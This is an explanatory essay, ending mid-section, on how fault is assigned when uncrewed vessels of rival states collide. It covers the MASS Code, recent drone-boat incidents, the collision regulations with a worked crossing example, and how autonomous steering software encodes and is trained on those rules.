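# Assigning fault when autonomous systems of rival states collide

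## What happens when two states' uncrewed craft collide

An uncrewed vessel is a boat or ship with nobody on board. A person may steer it remotely, or software may steer it, and many vessels switch between the two. Navies use them to patrol and fight, companies send them across oceans to gather data, and many now work within sight of ships from rival states. Two of them will eventually collide. The law of collisions at sea is old and detailed, but it developed around crews who could give evidence and courts that could make them do so, and neither is available when two rival governments' uncrewed craft collide.

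Suppose State A claims a stretch of sea and State B does not recognise the claim. Each has a small government-owned uncrewed vessel on patrol there, vessel A and vessel B. One night the two collide, damaging both but injuring nobody. By morning each state has publicly blamed the other's vessel. State A adds that vessel B had no right to be there, while State B maintains that the waters are open to everyone. Each state has the full records of its own vessel, but its only data on the other vessel come from its own vessel's sensors and any nearby radar. Neither will share its records with the other, and no court can force it to.

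### Who or what was steering

A person outside a remotely controlled vessel steers it over a radio or satellite link. Automated equipment carries out a fixed instruction. For example, a simple autopilot holds a heading whatever lies ahead. An autonomous vessel's software chooses its manoeuvres without a human deciding each one. The software detects another vessel, predicts where it is going and alters course, though it can fail to do so.

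The nearest thing to an official definition of "autonomous" is in the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted it in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary measure, and a binding version is due to take effect in 2032. Under the Code, as set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), processes or equipment are "autonomous" only if they are designed and verified to "determine control action(s) without human intervention". A "control action" can be gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out. The label therefore applies to functions more than to ships, and one vessel can have an autonomous lookout and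 a rudder that a person moves from shore. The operator is supposed to record which functions are autonomous, which human or software "agent" performs each one, who supervises it and from where. The mode of operation can also change between phases of a voyage.

Even on paper, the distinction between autonomous and remote operation is unclear. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the law of the sea scholar Friedman (2026) points out that the Code also requires human oversight and control, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the absence of human intervention. She adds that remote operation might not involve a human, since systems on board and ashore could exchange commands by themselves. Friedman used a late draft, but the adopted text does not settle her point. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, but remote operation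 only as operating functions from outside the ship.

The Code excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not require any of this paperwork for vessels A and B. State B therefore has no certificate to consult and must judge vessel A by what it can observe.

A state can observe very little about how a rival's craft was being controlled. The Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), for example, is a 16-foot boat of which the US Navy's supplier had delivered more than 100 by August 2025. An operator can drive it manually or pick a target for the boat's own systems to follow by radar, as Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*. The hull and wake look the same in both modes. Radio signals are a poor guide too, because a boat that steers itself may still send video home, and an operator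 may have been controlling a silent boat until seconds earlier. The operator also may not be at the nearest transmitter. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Russian attack boats in the Black Sea work with long-range aerial drones that can relay their radio links.

In a US Navy test in June 2025, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated, hit a support boat, capsized it and threw the skipper into the water. A person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), though anyone watching would have suspected the software. The people who could establish the cause were the ones running the test, whereas in the case of A and B, those people work for one of the accused.

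### Four questions that people run together

A state that says "Their drone rammed ours" is making four claims: that the other drone caused the collision, that somebody broke a rule, that the other state is responsible, and that the collision was intentional. Different bodies usually deal with each claim, and they use different evidence.

| Question | What it means for A and B | Who usually answers it |
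|---|---|---|
| What caused the collision? | A sensor fault, a software error, a lost link, an operator's mistake, or some mixture | Safety investigators, often from the flag state (the state whose nationality the vessel has); for naval craft, usually the navy itself |
| Who broke a rule of conduct? | Whether A or B failed to do what the collision regulations (COLREGs) required, such as keeping clear | For merchant ships, maritime courts and arbitrators |
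| Which state must answer for it? | Whether the conduct of vessel A counts as the conduct of State A, and what State A then owes | The two governments, by negotiation; an international court or tribunal if both consent |
| Was it meant? | Whether anyone ordered the contact, or set up the software to bring it about | Governments, often on intelligence they do not publish; occasionally a commission of inquiry set up by both sides |

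Who caused a collision, who broke a rule, who owes compensation and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, and the answer to one may not settle the others. Suppose a software error explains why vessel A did not turn. A may still have broken the rule that required it to turn, and State A may still owe State B for the damage, even if nobody intended any of it. Or suppose an operator in State B deliberately steered vessel B into A's path to see how A would react. B's conduct then caused the collision and was intentional, but A may also have broken a rule by keeping a poor lookout.

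A civilian accident covered in European boating news, in which an autonomous craft collided with a recreational boat, has the same structure. When SeaHelp, a breakdown service for recreational skippers, reported on the case, investigators had not yet established whether the cause was a technical defect, a software error, a remote operator's misjudgement or a combination of these. Officials also had not confirmed which boat was the give-way vessel, the one that has to keep clear. Even if investigators found a software error, they would still need the two boats' positions and courses to determine that.

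Most of the right-hand column of the table does not apply to A and B. Each state's investigators can examine only their own vessel. A maritime court would run into sovereign immunity, the rule that keeps a state's warships and government ships beyond other states' courts. An international tribunal would need consent from both governments, and neither has much reason to give it. The question of intent remains, and each government has already announced its answer.

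### How common such encounters are

Uncrewed vessels have moved quickly from trials to ordinary service. Vincent (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts deployed on 8 October 2026 with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel, the first US carrier group to do so. Navy spokespeople did not say which model it was. A rival navy that meets the vessel may therefore be unable to identify it, let alone know how it is steered.

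The South China Sea is closer to the setting of A and B. In June 2026 the Philippines deployed US-made Triton drones in its western waters to look for intruders (Chavez, 2026). Its military had recently revealed that China had quietly placed a floating platform with an antenna at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. China also has a mothership built to deploy and control more than 50 aerial, surface and underwater craft at once for ocean surveys (Lopez, 2026). It is hard to believe that a person steers each one. But "control" could mean anything from fixed survey routes to full autonomy, and a Philippine patrol that met one of these craft could not tell which.

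The encounter most like the running case took place in mid-June 2026, when an uncrewed boat called Lightfish came within several hundred metres of a Chinese guided missile destroyer, roughly 70 miles northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The boat is 12 feet long and belongs to Seasats, a small Californian company. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) reports that the company believes its footage is the first of its kind by a private US firm. Lightfish had tracked the destroyer on radar from about ten nautical miles. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, describe the destroyer's change of course as evasive action, but the company's chief executive, Mike Flanigan, told them that "we don't know the intent". The manoeuvre could therefore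 be interpreted in more than one way, even with video, radar data and a crewed ship on the other side.

The Chinese officers had the harder problem because they had no crew to hail. Altman and Rogoway note that a warship cannot be sure whether an approaching uncrewed boat belongs to a friend or an enemy. A flag or a painted name proves little, and neither does a signal from the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio.

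### What is on the public record

No accidental collision between autonomous craft of two rival states is on public record. In the best-known similar case, a 2023 collision between a Russian fighter and a US drone over the Black Sea, the fighter had a pilot aboard. A collision between two autonomous craft may already have happened without being reported, because losing an uncrewed craft is easier to keep secret than the deaths of sailors, whose families and colleagues would ask questions. A missing 12-foot boat may leave only an entry in an inventory, and a state that lost one while spying would have good reason to keep quiet.

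The record does include a collision between two uncrewed boats on the same side. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While Navy operators were trying to diagnose a software problem in it, another boat smashed into its starboard side and vaulted over its deck. The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive called the collision apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. In the footage it described, a grey boat lies adrift as a black one approaches at high speed, strikes a wave, rides over the grey boat's foredeck and appears to continue on its course.

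Nobody took this for an attack, because one navy was running both boats. If they had belonged to rival states, the same video would easily pass for a ramming, because it shows a fast boat hitting a helpless one without stopping. The video shows the impact fairly well but almost nothing of its cause. The crash looks innocent only once you know that people were troubleshooting the stalled boat, and that happened off camera.

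### Why a fight in war is a different matter

Uncrewed boats of two hostile states have fought at least once. On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced that one of its uncrewed boats, a Sargan-3000 armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun, had sunk a Russian uncrewed boat in the Black Sea. Sutton identifies the target as an improved Zafir, a small craft that Russia uses for explosive attacks, and calls the fight the first in which one uncrewed surface vessel destroyed another.

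The account comes only from the Ukrainian side, and Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026) present it as a claim in their headline, *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*. Warsight's *The first USV duel* (2026) leaves open whether the footage captured an unscripted clash or an opportunistic encounter. The reports also support less autonomy than the phrase "drone duel" may suggest. The Ukrainian gun was on a remote weapon station, which a person normally aims and fires from elsewhere, and Sutton does not say how either boat was steered.

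Even a complete account of the duel would help little with A and B. In an armed conflict each side may attack the other's military equipment, so the legal questions about the sinking are whether the boat was a military object and whether the attack put civilians at risk, not which boat should have given way. In peacetime the duty to avoid collision applies to both vessels, and a deliberate strike would itself be unlawful. The two situations also create opposite incentives for releasing evidence. Ukraine published its footage the same day because it wanted the credit. State A and State B will both deny having done anything, and the one with the more embarrassing records will be slower to release them.

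### Why a disputed collision can escalate

Governments might respond to a collision even if nobody died and the boat was cheap. Altman and Rogoway argue that destroying an uncrewed boat is a much smaller escalation than destroying a crewed one, and that in times of tension states already shoot at drones when they would hold fire against a piloted aircraft. Altman and Rogoway expect that destroying uncrewed boats that come too close could become commonplace. A boat's low price makes its loss easier to bear, but also makes the other state more willing to shoot at it.

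After a collision, State A might believe that State B rammed its vessel and order its patrols to fire on the next uncrewed craft that comes close. State B, believing the reverse, might then send a crewed warship to escort its next patrol. The dispute would now put sailors at risk, although neither government would have learned anything new about the collision. Warship crews have no trustworthy signal of how the craft ahead is steered or what it is about to do. An autonomous incidents agreement between rival navies would try to narrow that gap.

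After the Lightfish encounter, a foreign ministry, evidently China's, warned that close approaches to its warships could cause accidents at sea or in the air, according to InternetUA's *Американський морський дрон наблизився до китайського есмінця* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The Philippine embassy said it would remind all sides to avoid actions that could raise tension, and its statement also mentioned violations of the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

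In contested waters, it is difficult to discuss a collision without discussing who owns the sea. If one state lets the other's authorities investigate, it partly concedes the other's right to police the water. If a state agrees to an outside inquiry, it treats its own claim as open to question. The public already learns of collisions between crewed vessels in these waters through one government's account. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Coast Guard Vessel Hits Philippine Supply Boat in Spratly Islands*, for example, covers an incident reported by the Philippine Coast Guard.

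The facts of a collision can also stay hidden for a long time, even when people die. In August 2025 two crewed Chinese ships, a navy warship and a coast guard cutter, collided near Scarborough Shoal. Chinese officials appear to have acknowledged it only a year later, according to The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision*.

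## What the collision regulations require when two vessels meet

The collision regulations come from a 1972 convention. IMO's summary of it, *COLREG*, lists 41 rules. Twelve of them cover how two vessels should pass each other on open water, and these are enough to work out what duties A and B owed each other.

NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), a US government publication for mariners, reproduces the current text of the collision regulations. Rule 1 applies them to "all vessels upon the high seas" and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. Rule 3 defines a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The definition does not mention a crew, although a state might argue that a 12-foot boat full of sensors does not transport anything and so is not a vessel.

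A government may give its warships extra signal lights. Where a vessel's special construction or purpose rules out the standard arrangement of lights, the government may accept the closest possible compliance. Neither exception changes the steering rules. Sovereign immunity protects vessel A from suit in State B's courts, but vessel A must still keep clear. State A's claim to the water does not remove that duty either, because the steering rules depend on the vessels' positions and types, regardless of flag.

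In June 2017 the US destroyer *Fitzgerald*, heading south off Japan, crossed the track of the container ship *ACX Crystal* at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), officers on both ships ordered changes of course and speed only seconds before the impact, which killed seven of the destroyer's crew. The board applied the ordinary rules to the warship and determined that the probable cause was its bridge team's failure to take the early and substantial action required of the give-way vessel.

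### Duties in any visibility

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Rule 6 requires a safe speed, one at which the vessel can take effective action and stop in time. A vessel with radar must allow for the chance that the radar will miss small craft until they are close, which matters when both craft are small.

Under Rule 7, every vessel must work out whether a risk of collision exists, and if there is any doubt, it must assume one does. The main test is the compass bearing, the direction in which the other vessel appears. If the other vessel keeps getting closer and its bearing does not appreciably change, the vessel must treat the risk as real. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information. According to The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017), watch standers on the *Fitzgerald* repeatedly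 failed to match what they saw on radar with what they saw through binoculars, and the officer in charge believed the ships would pass no closer than 1,500 yards.

Under Rule 8, a vessel avoiding a collision should act in ample time and make one change large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, instead of a string of small ones. The two must then pass at a "safe distance", for which the rule gives no figure. The *Fitzgerald* made only a small change eight minutes before the impact, from a course of 190 degrees to 200. Without that change it would have passed about 1,000 yards ahead of the container ship, according to the NTSB reconstruction in Defense News' *Fitzgerald Revisited* (2020). Investigators could not determine why the destroyer had changed course, even though both ships had crews.

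Rule 2 qualifies all the others. A vessel that follows the letter of the rules may still be at fault for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, and a vessel may depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court's first appeal in a collision case, the judges Briggs and Hamblen (2021) rejected the idea that good seamanship could replace the steering rules. They held that Rule 2 justifies only a limited departure that passes a "stern test of necessity". Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the judgment to become the leading authority on the rules.

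### How each vessel gets its role

Rules 11 to 18 apply only when one vessel can see the other by eye. Radar contact does not count. Between two ordinary power-driven vessels there are three kinds of encounter:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line pointing straight out from its side, must keep clear until it is well past.
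- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses must both turn to starboard (right). Neither stands on.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of the other.

At night, a vessel's lights indicate which rule applies. It shows a green light on its starboard (right) side and a red light on its port (left) side, each covering 112.5 degrees from dead ahead, and a white sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees. If only the sternlight is visible from an approaching vessel, that vessel is overtaking. If both sidelights are visible ahead, the vessels are meeting head-on, and if only one sidelight is visible, they are usually crossing.

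Each side can therefore work out its own role, and the other's, without knowing the other vessel's name, flag or purpose. Briggs and Hamblen stress that the rules must work for amateurs and professionals of every nationality, including someone in a dinghy with an outboard motor and no radar. They say this is why the basic test is still a series of compass bearings, even though radar can now calculate the closest point of approach. This simplicity also suits rival navies that do not communicate with each other.

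Rule 14 does not define "nearly" opposite courses in degrees. Healy and Sweeney (1992), in *The Starboard Hand Rule Under the 1972 Collision Regulations*, conclude from inconsistent court decisions that an encounter becomes a crossing when each vessel's two sidelights are visible more than about 6 degrees off the other's bow. Engineers writing the rules into software need a number and have chosen different ones. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, use 10 degrees either side of the bow, while *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes earlier studies that used 5 or 15. Two craft could therefore classify the same encounter differently. The rules reduce this danger by requiring a vessel in doubt to assume a head-on meeting and turn to starboard, which is usually safe in a crossing too.

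Courts have also disagreed about whether the crossing rules apply to a vessel without a steady course. In the UK case, the tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting for a pilot outside the port of Jebel Ali, moving at one or two knots with its heading drifting between 84 and 112 degrees. The container ship *Ever Smart* came out of the port channel and hit the tanker. Two lower courts held that the tanker had no defined course, so the crossing rules could not apply. The Supreme Court disagreed because the two ships had approached on a steady bearing for 23 minutes. Nautilus Federation's *Evergreen appeal win* reports that, under the ruling, neither the give-way nor the stand-on vessel needs a steady course for the rules to apply.

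An American appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the *Keiyoh Maru*, a tanker leaving Long Beach. According to Healy and Sweeney, the tanker lost its claim to be the stand-on vessel because its headings and engine orders kept changing. If vessel B had been loitering on patrol, State A could cite the American case to argue that vessel A never had to give way, and State B could cite the British case to argue that it did.

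### The encounter between A and B

Suppose that on a clear night, vessels A and B carry lights visible from 5 nautical miles away. A steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). B is 4 miles east and 3 miles north of A and steers west at 16 knots.

Let **r** be B's position relative to A, and **v** be B's velocity minus A's. If neither vessel changes course or speed, B's relative position after time t is **r** + **v**t. The square of the distance between them is then

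|**r**|² + 2t(**r** · **v**) + t²|**v**|²

where **r** · **v** means multiplying the two east components, multiplying the two north components and adding the results. The distance is smallest at

t(CPA) = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the closest point of approach is

CPA = |**r** + **v** t(CPA)|

A negative time means that the vessels have already passed their closest point.

With east first and north second, **r** is (4, 3) and the range is √(4² + 3²) = 5 miles. A's velocity is (0, 12) and B's is (−16, 0), so **v** is (−16, −12), a closing speed of 20 knots. **r** · **v** is −64 − 36 = −100 and |**v**|² is 400, so the ships reach their closest approach in 100/400 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. B's position relative to A is then (4 − 4, 3 − 3) = (0, 0), so the CPA is zero and they collide.

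The bearing also shows the risk of collision, without any arithmetic. B lies 53 degrees to the right of A's bow and stays there as long as both hold their courses. Because B is on its right, A must give way. A lies 37 degrees to the left of B's bow, so B must stand on.

Suppose A turns 30 degrees to starboard while the range is still 5 miles. Its velocity becomes (6, 10.4), and the formula gives a miss distance of about 1.0 mile, with A passing behind B. If A waits until the range is 1 mile, the same turn gives a miss distance of only 0.2 miles, because the miss distance is proportional to the range at which A turns. This is why Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action".

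In the running case, A turns late, 12 minutes after the start, when the vessels are 1 mile apart. B turns 20 degrees to port at the same moment, and they collide about 2.3 minutes later.

| Manoeuvre | Range at the turn (miles) | Closest approach (miles) | Minutes from turn to closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turns 30° to starboard, B holds | 5 | 1.0 | 12.1 |
| A turns 30° to starboard, B holds | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
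| A holds, B turns 20° to port | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A turns 30° to starboard, B turns 20° to port | 1 | 0 (collision) | 2.3 |
| A turns 30° to starboard, B turns 20° to starboard | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Either turn alone would have prevented the collision by taking the turning vessel behind the other, but together they cancel out. Rule 17(c) is meant to prevent this. A stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a vessel on its port side, because a give-way vessel that acts late will probably turn to starboard. The Diplomat notes that US naval officers in training are repeatedly told never to turn left in a crossing. If B had turned 20 degrees to starboard, the miss distance would have doubled to 0.4 miles.

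These figures are for vessels modelled as points that turn instantly and keep their speed. Real boats take time to turn and usually slow as they do. If either vessel had turned half a minute after the other, the same calculation would give a miss of 70 to 80 metres, so a small clock error in one state's records could make a collision look like a near miss.

A's turn would also be hard to see from B. After both turns, B still lies to the right of A's bow on almost the same bearing. A camera on B would therefore show A's green sidelight in the same compass direction until the impact, much as if A had never turned. State B could publish that video in good faith as proof that A did nothing, although a good radar track should show the turn.

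When the crossing rule begins to apply also depends on the assumed range of the lights. The regulations require a masthead light visible at 5 miles only on vessels at least 20 metres long. On a power-driven boat under 12 metres, the masthead light need only be visible at 2 miles and the sidelights at 1 mile. If A and B are that small and carry the minimum, the crossing rule might not apply until six minutes before the collision, however long each has been tracking the other on radar. Until then, each must keep a lookout and assess the risk, but neither is the give-way or stand-on vessel.

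### Why both vessels have duties

In older judgments, courts called the stand-on vessel "privileged" and the give-way vessel "burdened". Healy and Sweeney object that both are burdened, since holding course and speed is also an obligation. The give-way vessel can plan a safe path only if the stand-on vessel is predictable. A US court said navigation would become "a game of bluff" if the stand-on vessel had to guess whether the other would obey.

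A vessel can hold its course without travelling in a straight line. Briggs and Hamblen draw on older cases in which a vessel kept its "course" while following a river bend or slowing for a pilot, provided the other vessel could reasonably tell what it was doing. A survey boat that turns at the end of each line might qualify, but a patrol boat following a search pattern known only to its own navy probably would not.

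The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the range closes. Healy and Sweeney quote a manual by Cockcroft and Lameijer that sets out the sequence:

1. At long range, before any risk of collision exists, both vessels may manoeuvre freely.
2. Once there is a risk, the give-way vessel must act early and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed.
3. When the give-way vessel is evidently not doing enough, the stand-on vessel must sound at least five short blasts and may take avoiding action itself.
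4. When the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help.

For ships crossing in the open sea, the manual suggests that the duty to hold course begins when they are 5 to 8 miles apart, and the freedom to act begins at 2 to 3 miles. At the speeds of A and B, ships 2 to 3 miles apart are six to nine minutes from impact.

The 1972 regulations first gave the stand-on vessel the freedom to act early. Before that, it had to keep its course and speed until the give-way vessel could no longer avoid the collision alone, and then had to act at once. Acting too early or too late broke the rule. Judging the right moment required knowing how well the other vessel could manoeuvre, which Healy and Sweeney call "virtually impossible at night". An unfamiliar uncrewed boat would be even harder to judge.

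Rule 17(a)(ii) says only that the stand-on vessel "may" act early, but courts have treated failing to act as a fault. In one case that Healy and Sweeney discuss, the watch officer of the *Stena Freighter* expected the other ship to pass behind him. He turned to plotting his position and sent below the only other person on the bridge. The other side admitted fault, but the court still put part of the blame on the *Stena Freighter*, mainly because it had sounded no warning. In another case, an English judge partly blamed the *Cinderella* for not slowing when the other ship was plainly going to cross ahead. The *Menelaus*, however, escaped blame after its radio calls, whistle and lights all went unanswered.

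The stand-on role does not excuse a vessel that created the danger. The *Auriga* was behind another ship on a diverging course when, about 2.5 miles away, it turned towards the other ship's path. The judge accepted that the turn had made the *Auriga* the stand-on vessel in a crossing, but gave it the larger share of the blame for making the turn. Healy and Sweeney report sharp criticism of the ruling for requiring a crew to watch for a ship astern that might turn and gain priority.

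Shared fault is common in the cases above. The US Navy's first account of the *Fitzgerald* collision faulted both ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Initial Report on Fitzgerald Collision*. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the *Alexandra 1*, the High Court still found both ships at fault. The tanker had failed to give way and the container ship had no lookout, according to EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*.

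B's bearing from A stayed steady for 12 minutes, but A did nothing until the range was 1 mile, a clear breach of its duty under Rule 16 to act early. B then turned the wrong way, and it may also have let several minutes pass without sounding the warning blasts.

State B has a defence, because the ban on turning to port covers only optional early action and does not apply at stage 4. Healy and Sweeney suggest that this is because an unorthodox turn may be the best one left at very close range. The defence fails on the simple calculation, since A alone could still have produced a 0.2-mile miss. But that result depends on how tightly A can turn, and State A holds that information.

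### Working vessels and fog

Rule 18 can reverse which vessel must give way. An ordinary power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance ("not under command") and a vessel whose work restricts its movement. The last category includes vessels surveying, clearing mines or conducting underwater operations. The rule has no separate category for uncrewed vessels.

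Suppose State A says that vessel A was surveying the seabed and could not turn freely. If that is true, vessel B should have kept clear, even though A had B on its starboard side. A vessel restricted in this way must show special lights, so B's camera footage could support or undermine the claim. If A was not showing them, B could not have known that it had to give way.

Under Rule 19, neither vessel has the stand-on role when the two cannot see each other in or near fog or other poor visibility. A vessel that detects another by radar alone must assess whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. It should, so far as possible, avoid turning to port for a vessel ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. If it cannot avoid a close encounter with a vessel ahead, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, and stop if necessary.

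In fog, B's state could not argue that the rules had required B to hold its course, and B's turn to port would still have been wrong. A would no longer have been the vessel required to give way, but it would still have acted too late. The two states therefore need to agree on the visibility from each vessel that night before they can agree on which rules applied.

### Encounters of three or more vessels

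The steering rules assign roles to vessels in pairs and contain no procedure for combining those roles when a vessel has more than one. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A vessel being overtaken must hold its course and speed. If a third vessel is crossing from its starboard side at the same time, the overtaken vessel must also turn to starboard to give way, which it cannot do while holding its course. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision ahead of strict compliance, but Lercher and colleagues point out that the regulations do not specify which duty should yield.

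According to Briggs and Hamblen, the stand-on vessel may change course when it must obey another rule, such as avoiding a third vessel, but the give-way vessel must still keep clear. This largely resolves the example, since the vessel in the middle may turn and the overtaking vessel must keep clear of it. It does not help a vessel that must give way to two others when turning to avoid one brings it close to the other. Rule 8 recommends a change of course only if it does not create another close-quarters situation, so the vessel may have to slow down or stop.

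Fishing boats and escorts are often present in contested waters. If a fishing boat had been close on patrol craft A's starboard side, A might have had a good reason not to turn early, though it could still have slowed down. State B would want proof that the fishing boat was there, and A's own sensors might hold the only record.

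## Whether machines can follow rules written for sailors

The rules require a give-way vessel to act "in ample time". A watch officer can judge what that means in the situation at hand, but a program needs a figure in seconds. Somebody has to choose that figure before the vessel leaves port, and the choice can decide whether it appears to have obeyed the rules or broken them.

### What software uses in place of judgement

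On an uncrewed vessel, the "proper lookout" of Rule 5 consists of cameras, radar and radio receivers. They feed a program that estimates each nearby vessel's position and motion, and the steering software works from those estimates alone. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated ship on just eleven numbers, which cover the ship's own speed and rate of turn, the distance, direction, speed and heading of one other vessel, and the way to the destination.

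None of the eleven numbers represents a light or a sound. If vessel A steered on similar inputs, five short blasts from B would not have affected A's course. A also could not have told a fishing boat from a patrol boat, and under Rule 18 that difference may decide who gives way. A human lookout also notices things nobody told them to look for, such as a line of floats marking a net.

Programmers usually substitute thresholds for "ample time". In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, the program considers another vessel only when the predicted time to the closest point of approach and the predicted distance at that point both fall below preset limits. A careful officer would start considering the vessel earlier in bad weather or if it was behaving oddly. A threshold stays the same in both cases unless a programmer made it vary.

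The same program then chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the planned one. This is efficient, but it favours the smallest change that avoids a collision, and a cap on the change at each step spreads the manoeuvre out. Rule 8 instead calls for a single change large enough for the other vessel to notice. A crew watching such a boat might see it drift slowly to starboard and not realise that it was giving way.

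The "ordinary practice of seamen" in Rule 2 is the hardest term to replace because it covers precautions that nobody has listed. The closest equivalent in that program is a fallback that slows and stops the vessel if no velocity meets every constraint. Stopping is often good seamanship, but it can be a mistake, for instance when a stand-on vessel stops in the path of a ship that was about to pass behind it. Because a program can check only the precautions that somebody wrote into it, a court can later find that it missed one a competent sailor would have taken, such as slowing down earlier.

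### A crossing rule that a computer can check

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about timing, such as "always" or "at some point in the next 75 seconds". Engineers use it to turn a traffic rule into a formula that a computer can test against a vessel's track. Müller and colleagues adapted earlier work by Krasowski and Althoff to write the duty to give way in this form. For a crossing, the formula amounts to:

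always [ a crossing encounter lasts for *p* ⇒ (a turn to starboard of at least 20° between *p* and *p* + *m*) and (no collision course at some point between *p* and *p* + 2*m*) ]

With *p* set at 60 seconds and *m* at 75, the vessel has 135 seconds to complete its turn and 210 seconds to get off the collision course, both counted from the start of the encounter.

A computer establishes whether there is a crossing encounter through three geometric tests:

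1. The other vessel must lie within a certain sector on the right. Dietrich and colleagues set this at 10 to 112.5 degrees from the bow.
2. Its heading must point across the first vessel's path.
3. The two must be on a collision course. Müller and colleagues draw a protected circle of 900 metres' radius around each ship and test whether the circles would overlap if neither ship changed course or speed. The ships must also be close enough to cover the distance between them within 420 seconds at their current relative speed.

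Each test gives a yes or no and a margin, called robustness, which is positive if the condition holds and negative if it does not. The size of the margin shows by how much the condition was met or missed. When two conditions must both hold, the computer takes the smaller margin. Checking a log this way can show how narrowly a vessel complied.

Vessels A and B start 5 miles apart and close at 20 knots. With the published settings, the formula gives this timetable:

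| Time from start | Range (miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 min 0 s | 2.3 | The crossing encounter begins |
| 9 min 0 s | 2.0 | It has lasted 60 seconds, so A must give way |
| 10 min 15 s | 1.6 | Deadline for A to have turned 20° to starboard |
| 11 min 30 s | 1.2 | Deadline for A to be off the collision course |
| 12 min 0 s | 1.0 | A turns |

State A's vessel missed the first deadline by 105 seconds and the second by 30. If State A had set the time horizon at four minutes instead of seven, the encounter would have begun at 11 minutes, and the vessel's turn at 12 minutes would have been in good time. The deadline for getting off the collision course would have fallen at 14 minutes 30 seconds, shortly after the two boats hit each other. State A could then have published an accurate log and an accurate check of it, and still shown that its vessel missed no deadline before the impact.

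The published settings produce odd results for small boats. If A had turned 30 degrees at the first deadline, it would have passed about 590 metres from B, which most people in a small boat would consider enough. It would still have failed the second test, which requires 1,800 metres between the centres of the two circles. Müller and colleagues took the settings from earlier work on open-sea navigation, and their simulated ships need nearly a minute to turn 20 degrees. A 12-foot boat can turn much faster. A formula shared by two navies would need different figures for different sizes of craft, and each navy would have to disclose enough about how its boats handle to justify those figures.

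The formula also has a gap, because it requires the vessel to be off the collision course only at some moment within the window. The vessel could turn away, then turn back and start a new encounter with a new window.

### Training against scenarios built to cause mistakes

If A had turned 30 degrees at 5 miles, it would have missed B by about 1,860 metres and no encounter would have begun. The formula would then count as satisfied, as it would if no other ship had been present. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it inflates compliance scores.

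Müller and colleagues trained their ship by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The ship gained reward for progress towards its destination and lost it for breaking the give-way rule or coming too close to the other vessel. Ordinary training used random encounters. The alternative method used a search program to find movements by the other vessel that would make the learning ship break the rule, then added those encounters to the training set. Each round of searching produced 16 new scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each.

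The researchers compared ordinary training with three versions of the search, repeating each ten times with different random starting conditions. They tested the results on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the search.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training against the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters, all counted | 95.7% compliant | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random encounters where the rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
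| Hard encounters, all counted | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Hard encounters where the rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

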